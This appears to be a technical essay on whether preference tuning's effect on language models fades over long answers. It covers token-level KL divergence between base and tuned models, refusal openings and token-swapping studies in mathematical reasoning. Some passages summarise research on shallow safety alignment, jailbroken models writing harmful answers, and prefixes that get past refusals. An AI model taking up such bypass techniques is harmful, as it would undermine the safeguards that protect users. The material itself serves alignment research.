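# Does preference tuning lose its hold late in long generations?

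## What preference tuning changes, and what losing its hold could mean

Preference tuning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which answers are better. Developers usually apply it after training the model on example answers. Together, the two stages turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that refuses some requests, tries to be accurate and writes in a recognisable style. Since 2023, researchers have compared such assistants, token by token, with the raw models they came from, and have mostly found a large difference at the start of an answer and a much smaller one further in. It is less clear whether the training wears off in long answers or the shrinking gap is a harmless result of how these models write. The distinction matters because models now produce reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens and work for hours on a single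 task.

### One token at a time

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

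The prefix is the part of the answer the model has already written, and the token position is the number of tokens in the prefix. In ordinary generation, each token stays in the prefix once it is written. After a hundred tokens, the model's choice of the next token depends on those hundred tokens as well as the prompt.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Given a question, it may answer. It may also repeat the question, make up several more, or add background, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). All of these are plausible continuations of a web page that contains a question.

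The definition has become less clear-cut since then. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models whose developers deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces late in base training. Such a base model is already partway to being an assistant before tuning, so a small gap between it and its tuned version is weaker evidence of light tuning than the same gap would be for an older model.

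### From base model to tuned model

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token training on example answers. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used their example answers to some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given the example's earlier tokens. At this stage, the model is therefore trained only on prefixes that are good, or at least that a contractor was willing to write.

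Preference tuning trains the SFT model further, using comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt; Ouyang's contractors saw between four and nine at a time. A second network, the reward model, is trained to give higher scores to the answers people ranked higher. If answer A scores one point above answer B, the usual formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

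The trouble is that the reward model is accurate only on answers somewhat like those it learned from. Push hard enough and the language model drifts to answers that score well and read badly, or to one high-scoring answer for everything. So developers charge it for moving away from where it started, and the charge uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

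KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

Suppose only two tokens could open an answer, "I" (on the way to "I cannot help") and "Sure". The tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1; the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15 nats.

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero for identical distributions. Later in the answer, the tuned model might give two candidates probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 where the base model gives them 0.93 and 0.07, a divergence of about 0.003 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of the models, so swapping them in the first calculation changes the result to 1.36.

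With the penalty included, RLHF maximises the average over the model's own answers of

reward(x, y) − β × ln( P_tuned(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) ),

where β sets the price of moving. Because an answer's probability is a product, the logarithm splits into one term per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out the accounts: the reward arrives at the last token, while every token pays β times its own log-ratio. Put the SFT model in the place of the base model in the two-token example. Drawing "I" then costs 1.50β, drawing "Sure" pays back 2.08β, and the average charge is 1.15β, which is β times the KL divergence. At β = 0.05, one of the values used in that work, this comes to about 0.06 of a reward point.

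The reference in that formula is the SFT model, so the penalty keeps a tuned model near its base only indirectly. It doesn't limit how far training on example answers had already moved the model from that base.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same penalised goal without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs, one preferred answer and one rejected, and minimise

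−ln σ( β × [ ln(P_tuned/P_ref) for the preferred answer − ln(P_tuned/P_ref) for the rejected one ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and P_ref normally comes from the SFT model. At the start of training the tuned model and the reference are the same, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Say training then raises the preferred answer by 2 nats and lowers the rejected one by 3. With β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Each logarithm is again a sum over all the tokens of an answer, and only the total enters the loss, so the formula is indifferent to whether the 2 nats come from the first five tokens or from five hundred spread evenly.

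Many current models are further trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores answers to problems in mathematics or code. Olmo 3 goes through this stage after SFT and DPO. Not every model still uses a KL penalty at this stage, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that Olmo 3 does not. Yet *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that a training method of this type without the penalty still left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged on competition mathematics, so something else must be limiting the change.

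### Four claims that sound alike

"Preference tuning loses its hold in long generations" could mean any of the following.

1. Convergence: at late token positions, the tuned model and the base model assign nearly the same probabilities.
2. Late decline: the tuned model's own answers get worse as they go on, by becoming less honest, say, or slipping out of character.
3. Failed recovery: once an answer has gone wrong, the tuned model carries on with it and does not turn back.
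4. Dilution: long documents and tool results weaken the effect of instructions that came earlier.

Convergence is about two models given the same prefix, and the evidence for it is good. Lin and colleagues, for example, measured a KL divergence that shrinks with position. The other three claims are about what a single model does, and convergence alone does not establish any of them.

When asked for instructions on breaking into someone's house, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a tuned model from Meta, opens with "I cannot fulfill your request." At the first token it is far from its base model, which might well have begun a list of tools. But if the base model is given the same request with that opening sentence already in place, it will most likely continue the refusal too, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to explain lock-picking. From there on the two models can agree almost perfectly,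 and the answer is as safe at token 300 as it was at token 5. In this example, the models converge without any late decline in the assistant's behaviour, because the text already written sustains that behaviour.

Preference tuning affects late tokens through the earlier words it has led the model to write. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested base models on 330 harmful requests. Making the answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share that were harmful from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect on harmless questions, where an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" was enough for a base model to produce a fluent answer.

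It is unclear how far this extends, because these answers are only a few hundred tokens long, and a polite opening may have little effect after fifty pages of working. A tuned model's output could also decline late in a generation while remaining very different from its base model's. For example, a model tuned only on short answers might fall into loops when it has to write a long one, even if its base model would not.

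*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the same mechanism, a model's tendency to continue whatever has begun, also preserves a harmful answer once one is under way. Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow when tuning changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, and deep when the model can recover from a harmful start. They compared tuned and base models along harmful answers from another source, whereas Lin and colleagues compared them along answers that the tuned model had written itself, which were mostly fine. If a tuned model matches its base model halfway through a harmful answer, it will do what the base model would do there, which is usually to keep going. The same convergence along the tuned model's own answers need not indicate a failure to recover.

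Dilution differs in that the text comes from outside the model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give a reason to expect outside text to affect a model differently from its own. They tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens that remain plausible at each step. It tends to fall as an answer grows, in base and tuned models alike, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the prefix with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Telling the model that an event had spoiled part of its plan also raised it, though less in heavily tuned models. So a model's own writing tends to narrow its options, and a surprising tool result can widen them again. An agent gets many such results during a task, and after each one its training may again have to influence what it writes next, whereas a refusal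 written without interruption includes no outside results.

### Which part of the training is under test

Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, which has been through both SFT and preference tuning. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama-2 and Gemma. Such a comparison cannot show which stage caused a difference between the two models, and there are signs that preference tuning often contributes less than SFT.

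Lin and colleagues studied two models tuned with SFT only, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, and one that had RLHF, Llama-2-Chat. In all three, only 5% to 7% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices, so a share this small is not specific to preference tuning.

A few developers release a copy of the model after every stage, which allows a direct split. Two groups have used these copies to ask where the variety of a model's output goes:

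| Model | Measure | Loss at SFT | Loss at DPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | branching factor, story writing | 42.3% | 20.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 13B | branching factor, story writing | 14.9% | 25.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | difference in meaning between answers, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | difference in meaning between answers, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% | Karouzos and colleagues |

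SFT accounts for the larger share of the lost variety in three of the four rows, but the split varies with model size and training data. The Instruct row is also not a clean test, because that model's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. Variety is also only a proxy for what matters here.

The evidence on behaviour leans the same way. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models took on contested topics. SFT on one set of real conversations raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Preference tuning on a standard dataset then changed little. The researchers call the effect minimal, which fits the DPO results, where no listed shift exceeds 0.13. It slightly understates the effect of SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference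 model, which raised support on climate change by 0.27. A likely reason for the small effect, the researchers found, is that the preferred and rejected answers in standard data differ mostly in style and hardly at all in stance. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO moved the model's stance substantially, while PPO still barely did. The weak effect of preference tuning in these tests is therefore partly due to the data. All the answers stopped at 256 tokens, so the study did not test long generations.

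The most direct evidence from a frontier developer comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2026, the team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the production versions, which had gone through all the later training stages, on tests of unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating at coding tasks. The team had not expected this result and warns against assuming that it holds for other model families.

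Comparing a base model with its chat version measures the effect of tuning as a whole. Attributing an effect to preference tuning requires testing at least the SFT model as well. Models from each training stage are available for some open families. *Represented but misread* (2026) used them to study a different question stage by stage in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Studies of token position have seldom compared stages this way.

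## How far tuned and base models differ at each token position

Claims that a tuned model converges on its base model rest on much the same procedure everywhere:

1. Take a prompt and a finished answer to it.
2. Give both models the prompt and the first t tokens of the answer, and record the probability each one assigns to every possible next token.
3. Compute how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
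4. Repeat for every t and for many answers, then average the results at each token position.

In step 2, both models read the same prefix and write nothing themselves. If each wrote its own answer, one different word early on would lead them into different texts, and a comparison at token 200 would mean little. Using a shared prefix also makes the result depend on which text the researcher picks, and researchers have picked quite different ones.

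For step 3, most of them use KL divergence. Lin and colleagues add a coarser measure. They have the tuned model generate text greedily, always taking its most probable token, and then check how the base model ranks each of those tokens. They call a position unshifted if the base model also ranks the token first, marginal if it ranks the token second or third, and shifted if it ranks the token lower.

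The tuned and base models can rank the same token first even when their probabilities differ widely. For example, if the tuned model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the position counts as unshifted because the top token is the same. But the divergence is 0.81 nats, and sampling from the base model will produce one of the other two tokens 60% of the time. The top token can also change when the probabilities are nearly the same. If one model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes at a divergence of less than 0.001 nats.

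### Answers the tuned model wrote itself

Lin's group ran the test on 1,000 instructions. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts*, the project's web page (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), puts the usual shifted share at 5% to 8%.

Many of the shifted tokens are words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank". In one example answer, the key word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's weight and length are at unshifted positions. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly teaches a style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. The claim about knowledge fits the data well. Whether tuning mainly teaches a style depends on what counts as style, because "cannot" and "sorry" are also among the shifted words, and opening with a refusal can determine the rest of the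 answer.

The divergence between the tuned and base models falls as the answer goes on. The probability that the base model gives to the tuned model's token rises, and is close to 1.0 near the end. That token's average rank under the base model drops below five soon after the fifth token. Some shifts still come late. "Remember", another frequently shifted word, opens the closing reminder that chat models of that generation often added. Because answers end at different points, an average over 1,000 of them spreads such a word across many positions.

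The early gap may also be the easiest part of tuning to reproduce. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) plots the divergence over 100 test samples and finds it largest in roughly the first ten tokens. Adding a simple linear change at the base model's output brought the divergence at those positions close to zero, so the two models differ there mostly in which words the last step of the computation makes more likely.

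### Answers that somebody else wrote

If the tuned model wrote the text by sampling, the measurements add up to a familiar quantity:

For a prompt x, the KL divergence between the tuned and base models over whole answers y, KL(P_tuned(y | x) ‖ P_base(y | x)), equals the sum of the KL divergences at every token position, averaged over the tuned model's own answers.

The RLHF penalty applies to this quantity, with the SFT model in place of the base model. The identity holds only when the answers were written by the model whose probabilities weight the divergence. *Features as Rewards* (2026) meets this condition by weighting the divergence between the trained and base models by the base model's probabilities on the base model's answers, and by the trained model's probabilities on the trained model's answers.

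Qi and colleagues chose text that a tuned model would almost never write. For each of their 330 harmful requests, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, which complies with such requests, write an answer. Then they measured the divergence of Llama-2-7B-Chat and the tuned Gemma-7B from their base models along those answers. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

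The high divergence at the start reflects the tuned models' stock refusals. On its own, the Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The later, lower part of the curve is harder to interpret. Halfway through a sentence about window locks, hardly any sensible next token begins a refusal, whatever the model's training, so low divergence there partly reflects grammar. Measuring divergence only where a sentence or a step has just ended would be more informative.

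*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B. On the same set of harmful requests, the gap between the tuned and base models fell from about 1.8 nats at early positions to about 0.5 later. The paper also counts the tokens at each position to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. Between the first three positions and those from position 15 on, the count fell from 45 to 35 in harmful contexts and from 30 to 25 in benign ones. The gap therefore narrows in both settings but stays wider on harmful material.

 

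The count compares base Llama 3.1 with tuned Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release. The harmful contexts also included prefixes designed to get past a refusal. "Later" here starts at the sixteenth token of an answer, far short of the lengths at which anyone would worry about training losing its effect.

### What an average can hide

Answers differ in length, so the average divergence at later positions covers only the longer answers. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are stock refusals that end by token 100, with a divergence of 0.01 nats at token 50, and the other 20 are long explanations with a constant divergence of 0.2 nats. The average is 0.048 nats at token 50 and rises to 0.2 by token 200 because only the explanations are left, even though the divergence within each explanation hasn't changed. In real data the average could just as easily fall, if the longest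 answers are mostly predictable lists.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) state in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* that their average disagreement at position x within a sentence includes only sentences of at least x tokens. Yang and colleagues use another convention in their theory, where a finished answer continues with end markers that the model predicts with certainty. If the answers in the example were padded that way, the average at token 200 would be 0.04, a fifth of the average over only the answers that reach that token.

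*Sparse but Critical* divides each token's position by the length of its answer. Every answer therefore contributes to the whole curve, but token 50 of a 500-token answer is plotted at the same point as token 2,000 of a 20,000-token one. The plots also show medians and wide percentile bands. Large divergences occur sporadically throughout individual answers, which a smooth average hides.

The opening tokens have by far the most divergence per token, but the rest of the answer could still have more in total. Qi's group takes its curves as a sign that most of tuning's KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens, which doesn't follow from a high peak. As a rough guide, the two values for Llama-3.1-8B give a total of 18 nats for ten opening tokens at 1.8 nats each, and 50 nats for the next hundred at 0.5.

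Small late differences can matter for behaviour too. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the tuned model gives a 2% chance to a token that would begin a refusal, while the base model gives it 0.01%. All else equal, the divergence at that position is about 0.09 nats, which is barely visible on a curve that starts at 1.8. But if those chances held at every token, the tuned model would start to refuse within a hundred tokens 87% of the time, and the base model 1% of the time. Finding out whether the tuned model recovers therefore requires letting it write.

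### Preference tuning by itself

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of preference tuning by comparing a DPO model with its own SFT checkpoint, both built on Llama-3-8B. The DPO model was trained with iterative DPO, which repeats the training in rounds and collects new preferences on the model's updated answers.

They drew 1,000 instructions from two public training sets, Alpaca and UltraFeedback. To estimate the KL divergence between the two models at each position, they sampled 1,000 tokens from the DPO model and averaged the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. The divergence was high for the early tokens and much lower for later ones.

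This is the cleanest evidence that the effect of preference tuning concentrates at the start of the answer. Both models had the same SFT, so SFT cannot explain the difference between them. However, the result comes from one 8B model and one training recipe, tested on general instructions, and the curve might differ for a harmful answer supplied from outside. The researchers also take the result as evidence that the preference signal in the training data is mostly in the early tokens. The curve is compatible with that, but it would look the same if the signal ran through the whole answer and the later tokens left less room for change.

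### How many continuations are left

The branching factor gives a way to think about that room. For a single position, the entropy H measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = − sum over tokens of P(token) × ln P(token)

Yang and colleagues average the entropy H over the tokens of an answer and raise e to that average. The result is the branching factor, the effective number of tokens the model chooses among. If a model chooses evenly among 12 tokens at every position, its branching factor is 12. If it always faces two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, its branching factor is 1.22.

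Those two cases are close to what the group found at the start of answers, where tuning can cut the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2. Over whole answers, tuning usually cuts it by a factor of two to five. The main tests used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with 50 sampled answers per prompt, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to news and story writing. The researchers computed entropy over only the most probable tokens, which together made up 90% of the probability. Their estimates also miss some rare continuations, so they treat the absolute values as lower bounds and trust the ratios between models more.

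SFT caused most of the drop in branching factor in a set of checkpoints from RLHFlow, the open project behind the DPO model that Qi and Qiu's group tested. On story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO or PPO then reduced it only slightly, to about 2.17. Iterative DPO reduced it less than ordinary DPO did. The divergence in *Shallow Preference Signals* therefore probably comes more from a change in which words the model favours than from a drop in the number of plausible words.

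A branching factor describes one model at a time, so two models can have the same branching factor and still favor different tokens. If the tuned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, and the base model gives them the reverse, both have a branching factor of 1.22, but the divergence between them is 2.65 nats. The twofold-to-fivefold ratio is also consistent with the finding that both models usually rank the same token first. Yang's group measured each model on its own answers, whereas Lin's group ran the base model on the tuned model's answers, which may leave it with far fewer plausible next tokens than its own answers do.

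Still, the same change in odds produces a smaller divergence when the base model's distribution is narrower. Suppose tuning doubles the odds of a particular word. If the base model gave that word a 50% chance against one alternative, the tuned model gives it 67%, and the divergence is 0.057 nats. If the base model gave it 99%, the tuned model gives it 99.5%, and the divergence is 0.0015 nats, which is 37 times smaller. Since the branching factor often falls over the course of an answer, the divergence would decline even if tuning's effect on the odds stayed constant.

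Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that a base model's uncertainty predicts where it will disagree with its tuned version. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-2-70B disagreed with the chat model at more than 90% of positions where it gave its top token less than a 10% chance. Its top token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the two models disagreed. Lin found that the base model becomes nearly certain of the tuned model's tokens by the end of an answer, which is consistent with this pattern.

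Divergence between two models can be largest in the early tokens even when their weights are identical. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with and without an instruction to answer safely. Across 500 of the model's own answers to harmful prompts, the divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and decayed after about the thirtieth. The instruction stayed in the context throughout, though its influence may have weakened as the answer grew.

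Fu's group also found that some tokens had higher divergences than their position would predict, including "Here", "Sure", "Certainly" and formatting marks such as the asterisks for bold type. Position is partly a stand-in for the kind of choice a model faces, since models mostly choose between helping and refusing at the beginning of a response.

One remedy would be to divide the divergence by the entropy of the two models, so that a disagreement counts for more where both are nearly certain. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this to find the tokens on which two models differ most, but does not average the score by position. The method mainly found formatting differences, such as whether to use a Markdown heading, and did not reveal more interesting differences in behaviour. Averaging the score by position would help to separate weaker training effects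 from a narrower choice of tokens, though the ratio becomes unstable where both entropies are close to zero.

### Newer models and longer answers

Llama-2, the first Mistral and the first Gemma date from 2023 and early 2024, but the general pattern has held up in newer small models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's three categories to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the figures for Llama-2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, changed fewer positions.

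The branching factor results are more mixed. Tuning lowers it less in OLMo 2 than in the Llama models. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B starts so low, at roughly 1.1 to 1.4, that Yang's group warns that estimation noise may distort the shape of its curve. A branching factor that low has little room to fall later in an answer, so we can learn almost nothing from a flat curve about whether the model's training still has an effect.

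Li and colleagues compared top tokens instead of whole distributions. Disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and a base model fell over the answer and stayed low, as in the earlier work. Within sentences, the disagreement was spread fairly evenly. But when they compared a reasoning model with much smaller non-reasoning models, disagreement dropped to about 20% of tokens and then rose back to about 30%.

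For ordinary chat models, there is little evidence beyond the first few hundred tokens. Qi's group quotes a 325-token refusal from Llama-2. Yang's group allowed stories of up to 1,024 tokens, but the branching factor does not measure the distance between two models. A low divergence at token 300 is weak evidence of what happens at token 5,000, especially after a change of topic or a new user message.

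Extending the curves would take fairly little compute for open models, since the tuned and base versions only have to read a long text. Closed models are harder to compare because their developers seldom release the base versions or the full next-token probabilities. The choice of text would be a problem for both. A chat model rarely writes 5,000 tokens unless the task calls for it, so the late positions would come from an unusual set of tasks. If the text were instead a long document by another writer, the results would reflect how the model reads unfamiliar text as well as how long its tuning lasts.

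## What swapping tokens between base and tuned models shows

A divergence curve shows where two models would choose differently, but not whether the difference matters. The models may diverge widely over "Perhaps" or "Maybe" and only slightly at a token that determines the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers insert tokens into an answer, either ones they choose themselves or ones from the other model, and see how the rest of the answer turns out.

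### Openings and refusals

In the simplest such experiment, Qi and colleagues made base models begin their answers with a refusal. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 68.6% to 2.1%. The four other openings they tried were less effective, including "I am unable" at 8.1%, "I apologize" at 14.4% and the least effective at 16.4%. The longer apology probably works better because "I apologize" can still be followed by "for the confusion" and then a full set of instructions.

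The right opening therefore gets a base model most of the way to the chat model's behaviour. With the same openings, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers, while the base model still gave them to between 2.1% and 16.4% of requests. Since the first words were identical, the remaining difference must come from changes that tuning made to the response after the opening. The experiment can't show how far into the response those changes extend, because a single model wrote everything after the opening.

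A model can also do well on harmful requests by refusing everything. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B for this using XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. When the answer began "I'm sorry", the model refused both kinds, including harmless requests such as how to stop a Python process. When it began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", the model refused more selectively, and only 0.2% of the unsafe requests got a harmful answer. With "Okay," and no blank line, 42.4% did.

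Those last two openings differ only in spacing and punctuation. In the researchers' examples, the opening with the blank line led the model to write reasoning about the request, while the other led straight to instructions. A blank line might have less effect on an older base model without Olmo 3's early exposure to assistant-like text.

### Two tokens at the start of a solution

Most experiments that swap tokens in long answers use models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is not preference tuning, and in mathematics its automatic check doesn't reward refusals, manners or style. But these experiments provide the best data on answers thousands of tokens long. Several of the models were trained directly from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, so comparing the two covers a single stage of training.

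Wang and colleagues first compared base and RL models on the same solutions, up to 4,096 tokens. The KL divergence peaked in the first two positions and stayed small afterwards, whichever model had written the text. They then tested whether fixing those two tokens could replace the training.

To choose the tokens, they took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write and sampled 16 solutions with each one to 30 training problems. They kept the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most often, without looking at the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B it was the full stop, blank line and "Okay" from the refusal test. (The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt, which the base model often does anyway.)

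On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this opening raised the base model's accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL version. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, the same as its RL version.

In one problem, for example, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the question is how many students the school has. When the solution began with "Answer", Olmo wrote five tokens and got 1002. When the solution began with "Okay", Olmo wrote 335 tokens of working and got the right number, 1251.

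The group also swapped openings between the models, changing models two tokens after the first blank line. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the RL model's openings, slightly more than the 75.1% that the RL model scored alone. The RL model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, against 41.7% for the base model alone. On these problems, then, almost all of the gain came from the opening, and the RL model added little when it continued the base model's openings. The 43.7% score may be partly an artefact, because a base answer that ends before any blank line leaves the RL model nothing to continue.

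Some openings produced answers twice as long but scored lower than having no fixed opening did, so longer working doesn't explain the gain. Placing "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71%, but placing it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

The word "okay" seems to get its effect from the training data, where it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's late base training. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, solutions that began with "Chicken" scored 77%, compared with 18% for a model trained on the original text. The model could already do this kind of working before RL, so RL mainly had to make the words that trigger it more likely. The probability of Olmo's two-token opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 during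 training.

How far this generalises is uncertain. None of the openings tried on Llama-3.1-8B helped, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions unprompted, gained only two or three points. The opening also accounts for less of the gain from training on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, it raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 12% to 23%, while the RL model reached 35%.

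Training can also lose its hold at the start of an answer. An RL version of Olmo-3-32B scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training but 54% with a differently worded one. Fixing the opening of the answer raised the second score to 92%, so the later tokens were fine once the opening was right.

### Borrowing tokens throughout the answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether the opening alone accounts for RL's gains on hard problems too, or whether the RL model's later token choices add to them. They used 120 AIME problems, with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. Both models received the same prefix at every step. When the models' top-ranked tokens differed, the researchers used the RL model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

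The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an answer of 6,200. The researchers then compared this mixture with several partial versions, sampling 16 answers to each problem:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
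| RL model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself, or 3.2 percentage points. The later tokens together recovered another 56%, or 5.2 points, but each added only about 0.02 points.

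The figure for the opening is uncertain. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs. In 43% of the mixed answers, "Alright" also replaced the word "Assistant", which the base model was about to write to continue the prompt's format, so some of the opening's benefit may have come from correcting the format. The estimate for the later tokens is more certain, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6 points, though these tokens might help less after a different opening.

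Most of the extra benefit depended on the RL model's particular choices of token. Taking a top-ranked token instead of sampling one makes generation less random, which could improve accuracy regardless of which model supplied the token. But when the researchers used the base model's top token at the points of disagreement, they got less than a third of the extra benefit (third row of the table).

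These choices are hard to imitate with a rule. The RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, while the base model hardly ever does. Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write it at set points, such as when it began a new heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Under another rule, they inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

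One successful answer shows the effect of a well-placed "Wait". The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. The solution had found 51 pairs in one family and 67 in another, and had added them to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading. The RL model supplied "Wait" instead, and the text went on to check whether the families overlapped. They share one pair, (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model wrote most of that check, although it had failed all 16 of its attempts to solve the problem alone.

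That answer contains 83 other borrowed tokens, so its success can't be attributed to "Wait" alone. In a different problem, "Wait" introduced a correct doubt about where the diagonals of a rhombus lie, but the solution kept the faulty assumption and got the wrong answer. Most borrowed tokens are also more mundane than "Wait". In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had always failed, three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary content words, many of them paraphrases.

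On the easier MATH-500 problems, borrowing recovered all of the gain for the same pair of models, 89% of it for Qwen3-8B, and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. Wang's group found no good opening phrase for a related model, so the Llama result suggests that RL can improve a model through scattered token choices even where no stock phrase is available, although the two groups tested different Llama models.

### Uncertainty matters more than position

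The tokens taken from the RL model are somewhat more common near the start of an answer. Zhang and colleagues divided each answer into ten equal parts and found that the RL model supplied 6.0% of the tokens in the first part, 3.1% in the eighth and 3.8% in the last. The second half of the answer still contains 42% of the tokens taken from the RL model.

They also tested how well different features identify the tenth of positions where the two models' probabilities differ most, measured by KL divergence. The score is the chance that a feature ranks a randomly chosen high-divergence position above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gives 0.5. Position in the answer scored between 0.55 and 0.57, and the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities scored about 0.95.

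This fits the sharp early peak that Wang's group measured. A base answer in this study averages about 3,200 tokens, so the top tenth contains around 320 positions, and two exceptional ones at the start hardly affect the score. Those two tokens look dominant on a curve of average divergence by position, but they add little to a count of all the places where the models differ.

Part of the strong link between uncertainty and disagreement is arithmetic, because when the base model is nearly certain of a token, only a large change in the odds can produce much KL divergence. The result also depends on how disagreement is defined. When it was defined by how much less likely the RL model made the token that the base model had written, the best single predictor scored only 0.63, though the researchers regard that definition as noisy.

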